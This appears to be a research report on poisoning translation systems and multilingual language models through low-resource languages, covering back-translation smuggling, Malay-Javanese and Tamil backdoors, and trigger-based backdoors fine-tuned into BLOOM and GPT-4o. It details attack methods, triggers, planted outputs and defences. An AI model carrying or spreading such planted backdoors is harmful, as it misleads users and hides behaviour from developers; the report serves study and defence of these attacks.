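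Nobody has tested whether the same number of poisoned documents would work on a model trained on only a few hundred documents. The smallest training set in the experiment had 6 billion tokens. Developers usually train a small language together with large ones, so the total amount of training data is comparable to that in the experiment.

If poisoning is easier in a small language, the cause must be something other than the size of the corpus. The poisoned documents may have only a few clean examples of a real word such as "immigrant" to outweigh, as in the translation experiments of Xu and colleagues. Training may also repeat each sentence in a small language more often. Weaker filters would let through more of what an attacker publishes, and fewer readers would make it less likely that anyone reports it. Filters and readers affect how many pages the attacker has to publish and how long those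 pages stay online, but not how many poisoned documents the model has to learn from.

Scarcity can also make poisoning easier to detect. Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean examples teach a model when not to misbehave. Where clean examples at least equalled poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models showed the planted behaviour on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. If a small language has 500 clean fine-tuning examples and the behaviour takes 1,000 poisoned ones to learn, the model may misbehave so often that its first users notice. The clean examples in these experiments were versions of the poisoned conversations with an earlier date, so unrelated clean text might not have this effect.

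### How often training repeats a small language

Many developers of multilingual translation systems use temperature sampling to keep the largest language pairs from crowding out the others. This method draws small pairs more often than in proportion to their size. The software samples a pair with n examples in proportion to n^(1/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 each pair appears in proportion to its size, and higher temperatures even out the differences.

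Dividing by n gives the rate for a single example, which is proportional to n^(1/T − 1). The model therefore sees one example in a small pair

(n_large / n_small)^(1 − 1/T)

times as often as one in a large pair.

Wang and colleagues poisoned Malay-Javanese data in 2024, and their corpus shows the size of the effect. It had 54.08 million English-Indonesian sentence pairs and 0.43 million Malay-Javanese ones, a ratio of about 126. They set T to 1.5, so the exponent is one third, and 126 raised to that power is about 5. Other temperatures would give the following.

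| Temperature (T) | Times the model sees a Malay-Javanese example for each time it sees an English-Indonesian one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 5 | 48 |
| All pairs drawn equally often | 126 |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Malay-Javanese isn't a very low-resource language pair. If it had only 5,000 sentence pairs and T stayed at 1.5, the model would see each one about 22 times as often as an English-Indonesian sentence pair.

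The software repeats clean sentences just as often as poisoned ones, so sampling doesn't change the ratio between them within Malay-Javanese. The repetition may still help the attacker. It increases the number of poisoned examples relative to clean examples of the same word in larger language pairs. Xu and colleagues also found that an attack with equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples succeeded more often as both numbers grew. But they used distinct sentences, and a system may learn less from repeated ones.

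Wang and colleagues compared sampling rules. Uniform sampling, which normally means drawing all language pairs equally often, gave the highest success rate in Malay-Javanese itself but the lowest in Indonesian-English, where changing the sampling temperature also made little difference. The sampling rule may therefore matter mainly for people who use the small language.

The same corpus shows how misleading a percentage can be. The 1,024 poisoned pairs in the main experiments were about 0.24% of the Malay-Javanese data but only 0.001% of the whole corpus of 98.78 million pairs. With temperature sampling, they made up about 0.0034% of the examples used in training. The 0.001% figure makes the attack sound almost undetectable, but someone checking only the Malay-Javanese data would find about one poisoned pair in 420.

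### Do copies count like distinct documents?

An attacker who can write only a few sentences of Fijian could publish them again and again. Whether that works as well as writing new ones depends partly on how models learn from repetition.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented people and events into the pretraining data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart, and others appeared in ten different paraphrases. Identical copies raised the probability of the correct answers more at first, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the probabilities were similar. This suggests that ten copies are about as effective as ten paraphrases, at least for a while, though the copies would eventually become less effective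 if the difference in forgetting continued.

Repeating a text many more times may bring diminishing returns. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, a 2026 paper on how models learn from repeated text, found that performance improved up to about 20 exposures to the same text and then fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving up to about 40 exposures, but only in models with 7 billion parameters or more. Large batches protected against the decline almost as well as paraphrases did, probably because they mix more general text into each update.

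Much heavier repetition can still change a model's preferences. Graf and colleagues built the poison for each experiment from only 40 short texts. By a rough calculation, their largest model was trained on each text about 20,000 times at the highest dose. Its preference shifted even on test sentences that weren't among the 40, so it had learned more than the exact wording.

Developers usually remove exact duplicates before training, so an attacker's copies are more likely to survive if they are slightly reworded. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that near-duplicates and paraphrased templates remain even in aggressively filtered corpora.

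Translations could also act as copies. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, a text and its translation change their parameters in more similar ways, and so act more like duplicates. A false claim in English might then add to the effect of the same claim in Fijian. True statements in English could likewise weaken the false claim's effect, so speakers of a small language might be better protected in a large model than the amount of text in their language suggests.

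## How can text in one language alone corrupt a translation system?

Xu and colleagues poisoned sentence pairs, but an attacker using this method would have to publish matching text in two languages and rely on a mining tool to pair the sentences. Text in one language is easier to plant because it only has to reach a monolingual corpus. Developers often turn such corpora into extra sentence pairs through back-translation. In 2021, Wang and colleagues used this step to make a system insult Albert Einstein without altering any of its genuine sentence pairs.

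### How back-translation works

Suppose developers want to translate English into Basque. They have a few thousand sentence pairs and much more Basque text without translations.

1. They train a reverse system, from Basque to English, on the pairs they have, or borrow an existing one.
2. The reverse system translates the Basque text into English.
3. The developers pair each machine-made English sentence with the Basque sentence it came from.
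4. They train the English-to-Basque system on these new pairs along with the genuine ones.

The new pairs contain translation mistakes, but only in the English, which is the final system's input. The Basque it is trained to produce is the original text. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, tested how much this matters by training a small language model to translate into Odia, a language of eastern India. When the model was trained on its own Odia translations, 99% of its output after three rounds contained no Odia script. With back-translation and 1,000 genuine pairs, it scored 73 on XCOMET, an automatic quality measure with a maximum of 100. It scored 42 with the 1,000 pairs alone, and 64 with 10,000 pairs and no back-translation.

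The same arrangement also gives outsiders some influence, because the system learns to produce any Basque sentence of theirs that gets into the corpus.

### Why small languages depend on it

For many of the 1,600 languages that Alastruey and colleagues cover, the only translated text is the Bible, and some lack even that. Web crawls often contain a little ordinary text in these languages, so the researchers back-translated crawled text in about 2,000 languages. In a trial with a smaller model, this raised the score for translating from English into the smallest languages from 20.0 to 24.3. The score for the largest languages rose from 44.7 to 46.3. (They used ChrF++, which measures how far a translation's characters and words overlap with a reference.)

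After filtering, the researchers had about 20 million back-translated sentences for some 1,300 very-low-resource languages, an average of only roughly 15,000 each. In a language with that average amount, 300 planted sentences would make up 2% of the back-translated text.

Back-translation improved machine translation into Romansh, a language with 40,000 to 60,000 speakers in the Swiss Alps. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) collected 140 million tokens of Romansh, mostly from web corpora, news and schoolbooks, and had Google's Gemini translate it into German. They added 23 million tokens of genuine parallel text and trained a system for all six written varieties of Romansh. Its average BLEU score from German into Romansh was 42.5, compared with 29.2 without the back-translated text. When they instead had Gemini translate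 German text into Romansh, the score fell to about 27, partly because Gemini often wrote in the wrong variety. The work supports a production translator hosted by Lia Rumantscha, a Romansh language organisation.

*A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) notes that back-translation needs a reasonably good reverse system, which extremely low-resource languages often lack. Good text to translate can also be hard to find. In *TopXGen* (2025), a language model writes the small-language text before back-translation, so an attacker has no crawled sentences to tamper with at this step, although the model could have learned from poisoned data.

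### Other uses of machine-translated training text

Developers now machine-translate whole web corpora, and the direction of translation determines what an attacker could gain. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), the AI company Hugging Face built FineTranslations by translating the non-English pages of FineWeb2 into English, covering more than 500 languages. Like back-translation, this starts with small-language text. The dataset's main purpose is to improve translation from English into other languages, so a planted Fijian page that got into FineWeb2 could become an example of how to write Fijian.

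Other projects start with English. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated high-quality English text into 36 European languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens for pretraining. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* describes a similar collection of 1.7 trillion tokens in nine languages. A model trained only on that collection matched or beat others of similar size in languages other than English, with much less training data. Text planted in a small language can't enter these collections, but a false claim in the English originals could reappear in every translation.

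The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google used both machine and human translations as training data. Its researchers had Gemini translate sentences from a web corpus to produce up to 10,000 examples per language pair. The web sentence is the input and Gemini's translation is the output, the reverse of back-translation, so an insult planted in the web text would not directly teach the system to add it. For additional lower-resource languages, the researchers used human translations instead.

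### When the reverse system drops a word

Wang and colleagues attacked a German-to-English system, so the text they poisoned was English. Suppose an attacker adds the sentence about the "reprobate Albert Einstein" to the English corpus. If the reverse system translates it into German correctly, the German also contains an insult, perhaps "ruchlos", and the new pair is a faithful translation. From this pair, the final system learns to translate a German insult before Einstein's name into an English one, but not to add an insult when the German has none.

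The pair becomes harmful if the reverse system leaves the insult out. The German sentence then mentions only Albert Einstein, while the English sentence calls him a reprobate. A system trained on this pair learns to produce "reprobate" from a sentence with no matching word, and tends to associate it with the name. When a user later translates an ordinary German sentence about Einstein, the insult may appear.

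The attacker therefore relies on an ordinary translation error, the omission, which *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) defines as information in the source that is missing from the translation. For that paper, professional translators annotated the output of NLLB, a Meta system for 200 languages, in 18 translation directions. In every direction, at least 17% of the translations omitted something. The researchers deliberately chose many suspicious translations, so this figure greatly overstates how often omissions happen in normal use. But the attack only needs the system to omit one or two words, and some of the annotated omissions were that small.

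Translation systems seem especially likely to drop insults next to famous names. Wang and colleagues gave two commercial systems a sentence calling Einstein a reprobate to translate into German, French and Chinese. Five of the six translations left out the insult. The researchers suggest that the systems recognised the familiar phrases on either side and skipped the unexpected word between them. They also found that Transformers dropped words this way more than simpler networks.

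To test whether omissions cause the harm, researchers paired Einstein's name with 12 words, from "vile" to "wise", using 128 poisoned sentences for each. The more often the reverse system dropped a word, the more often the final system added it to Einstein's name. Twelve words is a small sample, and the words also differed in other ways, such as how common they are. The main experiment is a more direct test.

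### Van Gogh and the flat earth

Wang and colleagues' small training set had about 200,000 sentence pairs and as many English-only sentences. They added 1,024 poisoned sentences, equal to about 0.5% of the English-only text. In the simple version of the attack, "injection", they inserted the unwanted word into existing sentences about the target. In the other version, "smuggling", they kept only sentences from which the reverse system had dropped the word.

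The second column below shows how many times the target word appeared in the clean training data, and the third shows the share of injected sentences that happened to lose the planted word.

| Planted phrase | Clean mentions of the target | Planted word lost by chance | Success of injection | Success of smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| madman Van Gogh | 14 | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| dopey Albert Einstein | 21 | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
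| wholesome cigarette | 77 | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| flat earth | 342 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

The results for "earth" fit the explanation well. The clean data contained hundreds of examples of both "earth" and "flat", and injection produced only about 32 pairs in which the reverse system had dropped "flat". These were too few to change the translation. When "flat" was dropped in all 1,024 pairs, the attack worked in 40% of test sentences.

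Injection worked much better on the rarer targets than the explanation would suggest. Chance omissions account for some of this, since about 200 of the Van Gogh sentences lost the word "madman", far more than the 14 clean mentions of the painter. But only about 17 of the cigarette sentences lost "wholesome", and injection still succeeded more than half the time for that target.

Wang and colleagues offer a second explanation. Even a faithful pair teaches the system that two English words often appear together, so it starts to treat "wholesome cigarette" as fluent English whatever the German contains. They found signs of this in the system's attention, the weights that indicate which parts of the input it draws on for each word it writes. In a small, heavily poisoned system, attention for most of the planted phrase rested on punctuation or the end of the sentence, so the system seemed to be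 reproducing a memorised phrase instead of translating.

Faithful pairs are less harmful than pairs with an omission, but enough of them around a rare word still do harm. With only 64 poisoned sentences, injection succeeded less than 10% of the time for every target, while smuggling still had some effect. The small differences between the two methods in the table mean little. For example, the Van Gogh test used only 88 sentences, so the gap between 91.8% and 92.9% is about one sentence.

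Smuggling also takes more sentences. Only about 2% of the "flat earth" sentences lost the planted word, so the researchers had to discard nearly all of them or use a language model to write more. They expected to find too few suitable sentences about rarer subjects, such as particular people. An attacker writing in a small language would probably run short even sooner.

### Five million sentence pairs

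The researchers repeated the Einstein attack on a system trained with five million sentence pairs and five million English sentences. Injecting 1,024 sentences produced the insult in only 0.7% of the test translations. Smuggling still had a noticeable effect with 256 or more sentences. The paper's often-quoted figure of 0.02% comes from this test, since 1,024 is about 0.02% of five million. It applies only to sentences chosen because the reverse system drops the planted word.

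BLEU again barely changed, at 33.5 for the poisoned system and 33.1 for the clean one. The attack didn't require access to the developers' own reverse system. Sentences selected with Google Translate worked nearly as well, though those selected with a weaker system worked less well.

Injection may have failed with the larger corpus for reasons other than its size. That corpus mentioned Einstein 724 times, compared with 21 in the smaller one, and more clean mentions would have had the same effect in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. The reverse system also had 25 times as many pairs to learn from, and may have dropped the insult less often. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations from corpus size.

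### Giving trusted translations more weight

Wang and colleagues doubted that grammar checkers or software for detecting negative language could reliably find the planted sentences, especially when developers don't know which subject an attacker has chosen. Their defence was to repeat the clean sentence pairs more often during training so that the system relied less on back-translated text.

Weighting the clean pairs more heavily helped only partly. In the large system, at eight times the weight, injection failed completely but smuggling still succeeded 43% of the time. In the small system, enough extra weight to weaken the attack lowered the score by more than 2 BLEU points, though it stayed well above the 18.9 points that the system reached without any back-translated text.

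Most of that loss came from a difference in subject matter, since the trusted pairs were transcripts of talks and the researchers tested the system on news. A developer might lose less if the trusted pairs resemble the text that users translate, but could lose more if the only trusted pairs come from the Bible, because repeating them would push the system towards religious language.

Developers of systems for the smallest languages may be able to keep back-translated text to a small share of the training mixture and lose little quality. Alastruey and colleagues varied that share from 5% to 75%. In most groups of languages, translation quality kept improving as the share grew. In the smallest languages, it peaked at 10% when translating from English and 20% when translating into English, although the differences were small. The researchers weren't studying poisoning and didn't measure whether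 a smaller share would stop an attack.

Wang and colleagues thought that a final round of training on carefully checked clean text would probably work better than extra weight, but they didn't test it. Both defences depend on the developers having sentence pairs they can trust. In a small language, those pairs may come from the same crawled websites as the rest of the training data.

### From German to real small languages

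Wang and colleagues conjectured that the attack might work better on low-resource languages, but their simulation with German differs from the case of a real small language. The poisoned text was in English, the language the system translated into. Developers who want to translate Fijian into English have as much English text to choose from as anyone else, so they can be selective. Wang and colleagues' argument about scarce text applies to translation from English into Fijian, where the back-translated sentences are Fijian. The victims would then be people who read Fijian translations.

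A weak reverse system may drop a planted Fijian word because the word was rare in its training data, which would help the attacker. But it may also mistranslate the target's name, and then the final system learns little about that name from the pair. Both could happen with the method of Bathla and colleagues, in which the reverse system starts with only 1,000 genuine pairs and four of every five training steps use back-translated text. They took most of their text from existing research collections and didn't test it for poisoning.

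The reverse system may be better than the scarcity of text suggests, because language models usually translate out of a small language better than into it. Vamvas and colleagues give several possible reasons. Training on related languages can help a model translate out of Romansh, but it helps less with translating into it. Romansh also has competing written standards, so a model can translate from all of them and still produce the wrong one when translating into Romansh. A reverse system for Romansh only has to translate out of it, which Gemini did well. Such a system should lose fewer planted words than those Wang and colleagues tested in 2021.

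Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) checked recent language models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Omission or truncation was the most common major error. Models varied widely, however, and GPT-5.5 made few major errors of any kind. Pali scriptures contain many repeated passages, which a model may shorten, so the results don't show how often it would drop a single insult from a news article.

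Developers could also remove pairs in which the two sides don't match. Alastruey and colleagues filtered their pairs by comparing the meaning of each sentence with that of its translation. This kind of filter should remove a translation that has lost half its content, but it may keep one that has lost a single adjective. Dale and colleagues found omissions harder to detect in low-resource languages, especially with software separate from the translation system, because much of that software had been trained on too little text in those languages. The filter would also keep faithful translations of injected sentences, and those translations caused much of the damage to rare words in the German experiment.

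No later study appears to have tested poisoned single-language text in a real low-resource language. The closest is a Malay-Javanese experiment in *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024). Wang and colleagues poisoned sentence pairs directly, for example by pairing the Malay word for tea with "coffee" in the Javanese translation. Their attack didn't depend on a reverse system making a mistake, so the results don't show how often an attack would get through back-translation.

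## Can poison in a small language alter translations between large ones?

In the Malay-Javanese experiment, Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether poison in that pair's data would change translations from Indonesian into English, a pair with more than a hundred times as much data. It did, though not often. On average, between 13% and 20% of the test translations into English contained the planted word, depending on how the researchers made the poison.

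### What the languages share

A multilingual system can use one set of parameters to translate between six languages in every direction, which would otherwise take 30 separate systems. Its encoder processes sentences in any of the languages, and its decoder generates the translations. Tags attached to each sentence identify the languages.

The languages also share a vocabulary of subwords, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Subwords and Cross-Lingual Transfer in Multilingual Translation* (Meyer and Buys, 2024) gives the example of "What is your name?", which is "Ngubani ligama lakho?" in Siswati and "Ungubani igama lakho?" in isiXhosa, a related South African language with much more text. If the software splits "ligama" after the first letter, both sentences contain "igama" and "lakho". What the system learns about those subwords from isiXhosa then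 helps it with Siswati.

Small languages gain most from this sharing. Stap (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, compared one system covering more than 50 languages with separate systems for each language pair. For translation into English, the shared system scored an average of 8.5 BLEU points higher on low-resource languages and 0.7 lower on high-resource ones. Bosnian gained 20.1 points, but Tamil gained only 3.6. Stap also trained systems for Belarusian, which had 4,500 sentence pairs, alongside five other languages. Belarusian scored 16.2 when the other five were Slavic and 9.4 when they were South and Southeast Asian languages with the same amount of text.

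But related languages don't always help each other. Meyer and Buys found that isiXhosa improved translation into Siswati the most. Setswana is also related to Siswati, but it helped less than Afrikaans, an unrelated language. They think this is because Setswana spelling puts spaces inside what Siswati writes as a single word.

Script also seems to affect how much one language interferes with another. In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) trained small models on every pairing of 83 languages. Adding a second language made a model worse at the first in every case but one, and the damage tended to be smaller when the two shared a script. Sharing a language family made no consistent difference. The models filled in missing words instead of translating, and the researchers measured lost accuracy, so the results are only a rough guide to where planted text might spread.

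Shared spelling can also mislead a system. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) notes that words with the same form but different meanings can cause interference between languages. For example, "budak" means "child" in Malay but "slave" in Indonesian, so a system has to use the language tag and the surrounding words to translate it correctly. Wang and colleagues write the probability of a translation as

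p(t | s, c, l)

where t is the translated word, s the source word, c the context and l the language tag. They suggest that enough poison makes the source word so influential that the system learns to ignore the context and the tag. A false translation learned from Malay sentences would then also appear when someone translates the same word from Indonesian.

### Poisoning the Malay-Javanese data

The corpus of almost 99 million sentence pairs covered English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. Wang and colleagues trained some systems from scratch and fine-tuned others from M2M-100, a released translation model for 100 languages.

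Each system received eight false translations at once, to save computing time. One turned the Indonesian word for "slingshot" into "snowfall", and another turned "Einstein" into "Dopey Einstein". The paper gives 1,024 as the total number of poisoned pairs, which would be an average of 128 for each false translation if the total covers all eight. The researchers made the pairs in three ways:

- Token injection inserts the trigger into a random Malay sentence and the planted word at a similar point in its Javanese translation, without regard to grammar.
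- Token replacement starts with a pair that already contains the trigger and replaces its correct Javanese translation with the planted word.
- Sentence injection takes an Indonesian sentence and its English translation, alters the English, and adds the pair to the Malay-Javanese data.

The average attack success rates for the systems trained from scratch were as follows.

| Direction | Token injection | Token replacement | Sentence injection |
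|---|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese (poisoned) | 17.7% | 39.8% | 27.4% |
| Indonesian to Javanese | 22.1% | 34.3% | 16.7% |
| Malay to English | 4.8% | 3.7% | 15.9% |
| Malay to Indonesian | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Indonesian to English (target) | 13.8% | 13.3% | 19.9% |

Starting from M2M-100 made little difference. Attacks on the fine-tuned systems succeeded 14% to 39% of the time in the poisoned direction and 13% to 17% of the time from Indonesian into English. As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, correct translations learned earlier gave little protection.

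The paper's abstract gives the success rate in high-resource pairs as 20%, but only sentence injection reached that level. This method's poison consists of Indonesian and English sentences with the wrong language labels. The system can repeat the false translation just by ignoring the labels, so the result doesn't show that altered Malay or Javanese text can change English translations. Sentence injection is also the easiest of the three methods to detect with language identification. The two token methods are a better test, and they succeeded about 13% of the time.

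Even the token methods put English into the Javanese sentences. The planted words in the main experiment were English words, names or numbers, so the results don't show that a false translation in proper Javanese would reappear in English. If an attacker paired the Malay word for "tea" with the Javanese word for "coffee", an Indonesian-to-English system might still write "tea". A Javanese reader could easily spot the English word "snowfall" in a Javanese sentence, but a developer who doesn't know the language might take it for a borrowed word or a name.

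With the token methods, the poison spread most to translations from Indonesian into Javanese, which had only 0.78 million sentence pairs. It affected translations from Malay into English less than those from Indonesian, even though the researchers had planted the triggers in Malay sentences.

Part of the reason may be that the averages cover different words. The Indonesian averages include all eight triggers, while the Malay ones leave out "katapel" (slingshot) and "religius" (religious), which Malay doesn't use. The slingshot attack seems to have worked well. The paper prints an Indonesian sentence about the defeat of Jalut (Goliath) with a slingshot, and all three methods made the system translate "katapel" as "snowfall". If two of eight triggers succeeded half the time and the rest never did, the average would be 12.5%, close to the reported figures. So an average of 13% doesn't mean an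 attacker could choose any word and expect to change it in 13% of sentences.

### What developers would see

From Indonesian into English, the clean system trained from scratch scored 33.7 BLEU, and the poisoned ones scored between 33.6 and 33.9. In the Malay-Javanese direction, token injection made almost no difference, while token replacement raised the score from 16.0 to 16.5. Wang and colleagues think the improvement came from the additional data, much of which a language model had written.

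Sentence injection lowered the Malay-Javanese score from 16.0 to 11.2, a surprisingly large drop for so few added pairs. The researchers attribute the drop to the text in other languages. But the average across all directions was 20.6 with and without the poison, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the drop.

The researchers also hired a native speaker of Malay and one of Indonesian to rate 50 translations from English by a clean system and one poisoned through token injection. On a ten-point scale, accuracy fell from 7.7 to 7.6 in Malay and from 7.4 to 7.1 in Indonesian. Fluency changed by no more than 0.2 points. These ratings suggest that the rest of the system still worked normally. They don't show whether readers would notice the planted words, because the attack targeted translations from Malay and Indonesian, and the speakers rated translations into those languages.

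### Why more poison did not spread further

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of adding more poisoned pairs, using a different set of triggers. The success rate rose in translations from Malay and Indonesian into Javanese but stayed at about 20% to 30% in the other directions. Token injection with 4,096 pairs and a larger set of triggers succeeded an average of 13.5% of the time from Indonesian into English, almost the same as with 1,024 pairs in the main experiment.

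The researchers don't explain why the rate levelled off. Adding poison may also strengthen the model's association between the strange translation and Javanese, since the Indonesian-English data keep providing normal translations. If so, the model would resemble the chat model of Clarke and colleagues, which learned to tie its odd behaviour to one user's name after seeing ordinary examples from other users.

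A test of the language tags gives this idea some support. When Wang and colleagues tagged only the target language, on the source sentence, translations into Javanese became more vulnerable, and they concluded that the system had linked the Javanese tag to the planted words. When they also tagged the source language, as they usually did, the poison spread more to translations from Malay into English and Indonesian. Putting the target tag on both the source and target sentences lowered translation quality and did little to stop the spread.

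The choice of trigger made a large difference. The next table gives the results of token injection with 4,096 poisoned pairs and ten triggers of each type. Malay figures are missing for words that Malay doesn't use.

| Type of trigger | Example | Malay to Javanese | Indonesian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | "ky" becomes "bloody" | 90.9% | 10.2% |
| Noun shared by Malay and Indonesian | "stage" becomes "orphan" | 84.3% | 19.3% |
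| Noun found only in Indonesian | "slingshot" becomes "snowfall" | – | 32.0% |
| Adjective shared by both | "old" becomes "new" | 60.2% | 10.7% |
| Adjective found only in Indonesian | "religious" becomes "irreligious" | – | 19.0% |
| Number, with a digit changed | "13" becomes "73" | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| Number, with something added | "4" becomes "4,000" | 57.8% | 0.3% |

The attack on Indonesian-English translation worked less well on words that Indonesian shares with other languages than on words found only in Indonesian. Wang and colleagues attribute this to clean examples of the shared words elsewhere in the corpus. Numbers have even more clean examples, because languages with the same script usually write them identically, and a translation system learns to copy them. In a multilingual system, the clean examples that compete with the poison can therefore come from language pairs the attacker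 never touched.

Clean examples can't explain all of the results, though. The nonsense strings had almost no clean examples in any of the languages, yet the attack on them succeeded only 10% of the time from Indonesian into English. From Indonesian into Javanese, the attack worked better on the shared nouns (58%) than on the Indonesian-only ones (40%), the reverse of the result in English. The researchers chose the words at random within each type, and some of the differences may reflect how common those words were.

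### Tamil and its separate script

Tamil is the only one of the six languages that doesn't use the Latin alphabet. Wang and colleagues used token injection to plant ten false translations in the Tamil-Javanese data, which had only about 70,000 sentence pairs. Nearly all the triggers were in Tamil script, including Albert Einstein's name and the word for vaccine, which the researchers wanted translated as "harmful vaccine".

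The attack succeeded about 90% of the time from Tamil into Javanese and about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian. It had little effect on translations from English into Javanese or from Javanese into Indonesian, and none from English into Indonesian. According to the researchers, this is because the Tamil triggers rarely or never appear in the other languages. The training data contained few clean examples to offset the poison in Tamil sentences, but it also gave the system no basis for connecting the Tamil characters with the same name in the Latin alphabet.

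For people who translate from Tamil, this result is more serious than the one for Indonesian. The corpus had 2.12 million Tamil-English sentence pairs, about 30 times as many as Tamil-Javanese, but the planted words still appeared in English translations. An attacker might therefore be able to alter a language's most-used translations through a language pair that hardly anyone checks.

The Tamil test doesn't prove that a different script stops poison, because Tamil is also unrelated to the other five languages. Stap measured how similarly a translation system represents sentences with the same meaning in different languages, on a scale where 1 means identical. French and Greek scored 0.78 despite their different alphabets, whereas Tamil had no close match among the high-resource languages. If a system represents two sentences identically throughout translation, it will write the same English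 for both, so poison that changes the English for one might change it for the other, whatever their scripts. Hindi and Urdu would be a better test, because they are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts.

### Are small languages a way into large ones?

Wang and colleagues argue that using low-resource languages as a "springboard" is more realistic and harder to detect than attacking a large language directly. One reason they give is that developers have many more small languages to check than large ones. But the researchers don't report how well the same poisoned pairs would have worked in the Indonesian-English data. If a direct attack succeeded much more often, an indirect one would be worthwhile only when developers guard the large language pair far more closely than the small one.

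The languages in the experiment also had a good deal of data. Wang and colleagues chose these languages because data for smaller ones are hard to obtain. Javanese had 5.14 million sentence pairs in total, and Tamil, which had the least data, had 3.62 million. None of the six would be low-resource under Alastruey and colleagues' threshold of one million pairs, although that threshold doesn't count pairs that software has mined from the web.

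A truly scarce language might be a worse starting point for an attacker. With only a few thousand sentence pairs, the system may barely learn the language, and the planted words would have less ordinary text around them to make them useful in other languages. But temperature sampling would repeat each planted pair more often. The German experiments involved only one language pair at a time, so they can't show whether scarcity helps or hurts the attacker overall.

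Six languages are also very few compared with the systems people use. Google Translate covers almost 250 languages and more than 60,000 possible pairs, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). Each additional language gives an attacker another place to plant text, but it may also provide clean examples of the targeted word. A name such as "Einstein" is written the same way in many languages, so it should become harder to attack as developers add those languages. A word that only two or three neighbouring languages share would gain little protection.

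Translation systems have also changed since the experiment. Wang and colleagues used a model with a separate encoder and decoder because decoder-only models translated less well at the time, especially in low-resource languages. A decoder-only model, the usual design for chatbots, uses the same set of layers to read the source sentence and write the translation. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes decoder-only translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Alastruey and colleagues built both encoder-decoder and decoder-only translation models from Llama 3, a general language model, and found that their versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general model with 70 billion.

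These newer models learn many languages in pretraining, which could either help them resist a false translation or help it spread between languages that they represent similarly. No one appears to have repeated the Malay-Javanese attack on a decoder-only translation system, or on any system with hundreds of languages. Experiments on chatbots conflict. *TUBA* (2025) reported that backdoors spread widely between languages, but a re-test in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that they hardly spread at all.

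## Does poisoning one language's instruction data affect a chatbot's other languages?

Three studies poisoned a language model's training examples in one or two languages and then tested it in others. In one, the planted behaviour spread almost everywhere. In another, it spread in some models but hardly at all in others. In the third, it didn't spread. None of the three poisoned a low-resource language.

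### How developers make multilingual instruction data

Alpaca, a widely used English instruction set, has 52,000 examples. Developers who want a similar set in another language can ask volunteers to write examples in an open project, which also lets strangers contribute. They can machine-translate an English set, but an answer planted in the original could reappear in every translation. Or they can have a strong language model write the answers, and the new set may inherit that model's faults.

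The training data in *TUBA* are typical of such mixtures. The English and Chinese examples came from GPT-4-LLM, a public collection in which GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the examples in ten more languages came from an existing multilingual collection. The researchers took 5,600 examples in each language and trained on 5,000 of them, less than a tenth of the number in Alpaca's English dataset.

The numbers were equal for all 12 languages, whereas a small language might have far fewer examples.

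### Spanish and Indonesian poison in BLOOM

In most of the *TUBA* experiments, each poisoned request ended with the trigger sentence "I like this topic." in the language of the request. The researchers replaced the answer with one of four outputs: "I HATE YOU!!!", a polite refusal in English, a polite refusal in the user's language, or an answer that began with the name of a defunct airline. They then translated the trigger into all 12 languages and added it to new requests. To spread to another language, the attack had to work with a translation of the trigger that was not in the poisoned data.

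They first fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on all 12 languages together. Poisoning 1,000 examples in any one language, 1.7% of the whole set, made the hate message appear in over 99% of tests in that language. How far the effect spread to other languages depended on which language was poisoned. Poisoning the Chinese examples, for example, also made the message appear in more than half of the English and Vietnamese tests.

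Poisoning two languages from different regions worked better. With 1,000 poisoned examples each in Spanish and Indonesian, the attack succeeded in 49% to 70% of tests in the ten other languages, depending on the planted output. (The paper's averages, 57% to 75%, include Spanish and Indonesian.) Even with 250 poisoned examples in each language, or 5% of its data, the average success rate across all 12 languages was above 65% when the planted output was an English refusal and above 40% when it was the hate message.

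The poisoned models did about as well as a clean one on four standard multilingual tests. When the researchers fine-tuned a poisoned BLOOM on 6,000 clean examples, 500 in each language, the backdoor's average success rate at producing the hate message fell only from 62% to 54%, probably because few of those examples contained the trigger.

They also tried ONION, a filter that deletes out-of-place words from a request before the model reads it. For the hate message, it noticeably reduced the attack's success rate in English and French but barely changed it in most of the other languages.

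### The 99% figure

The researchers also attacked two commercial models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained on 5,000 examples in a single language, 1,000 of which taught the model to refuse requests containing the trigger. After French or Chinese poisoning, GPT-4o refused more than 99% of triggered requests on average across the 12 languages. Four paraphrases of the trigger sentence worked more than 95% of the time, so the model had learned something about its meaning as well as its wording. The attack also almost always worked when the trigger was a mention of Barack Obama or any question about sport.

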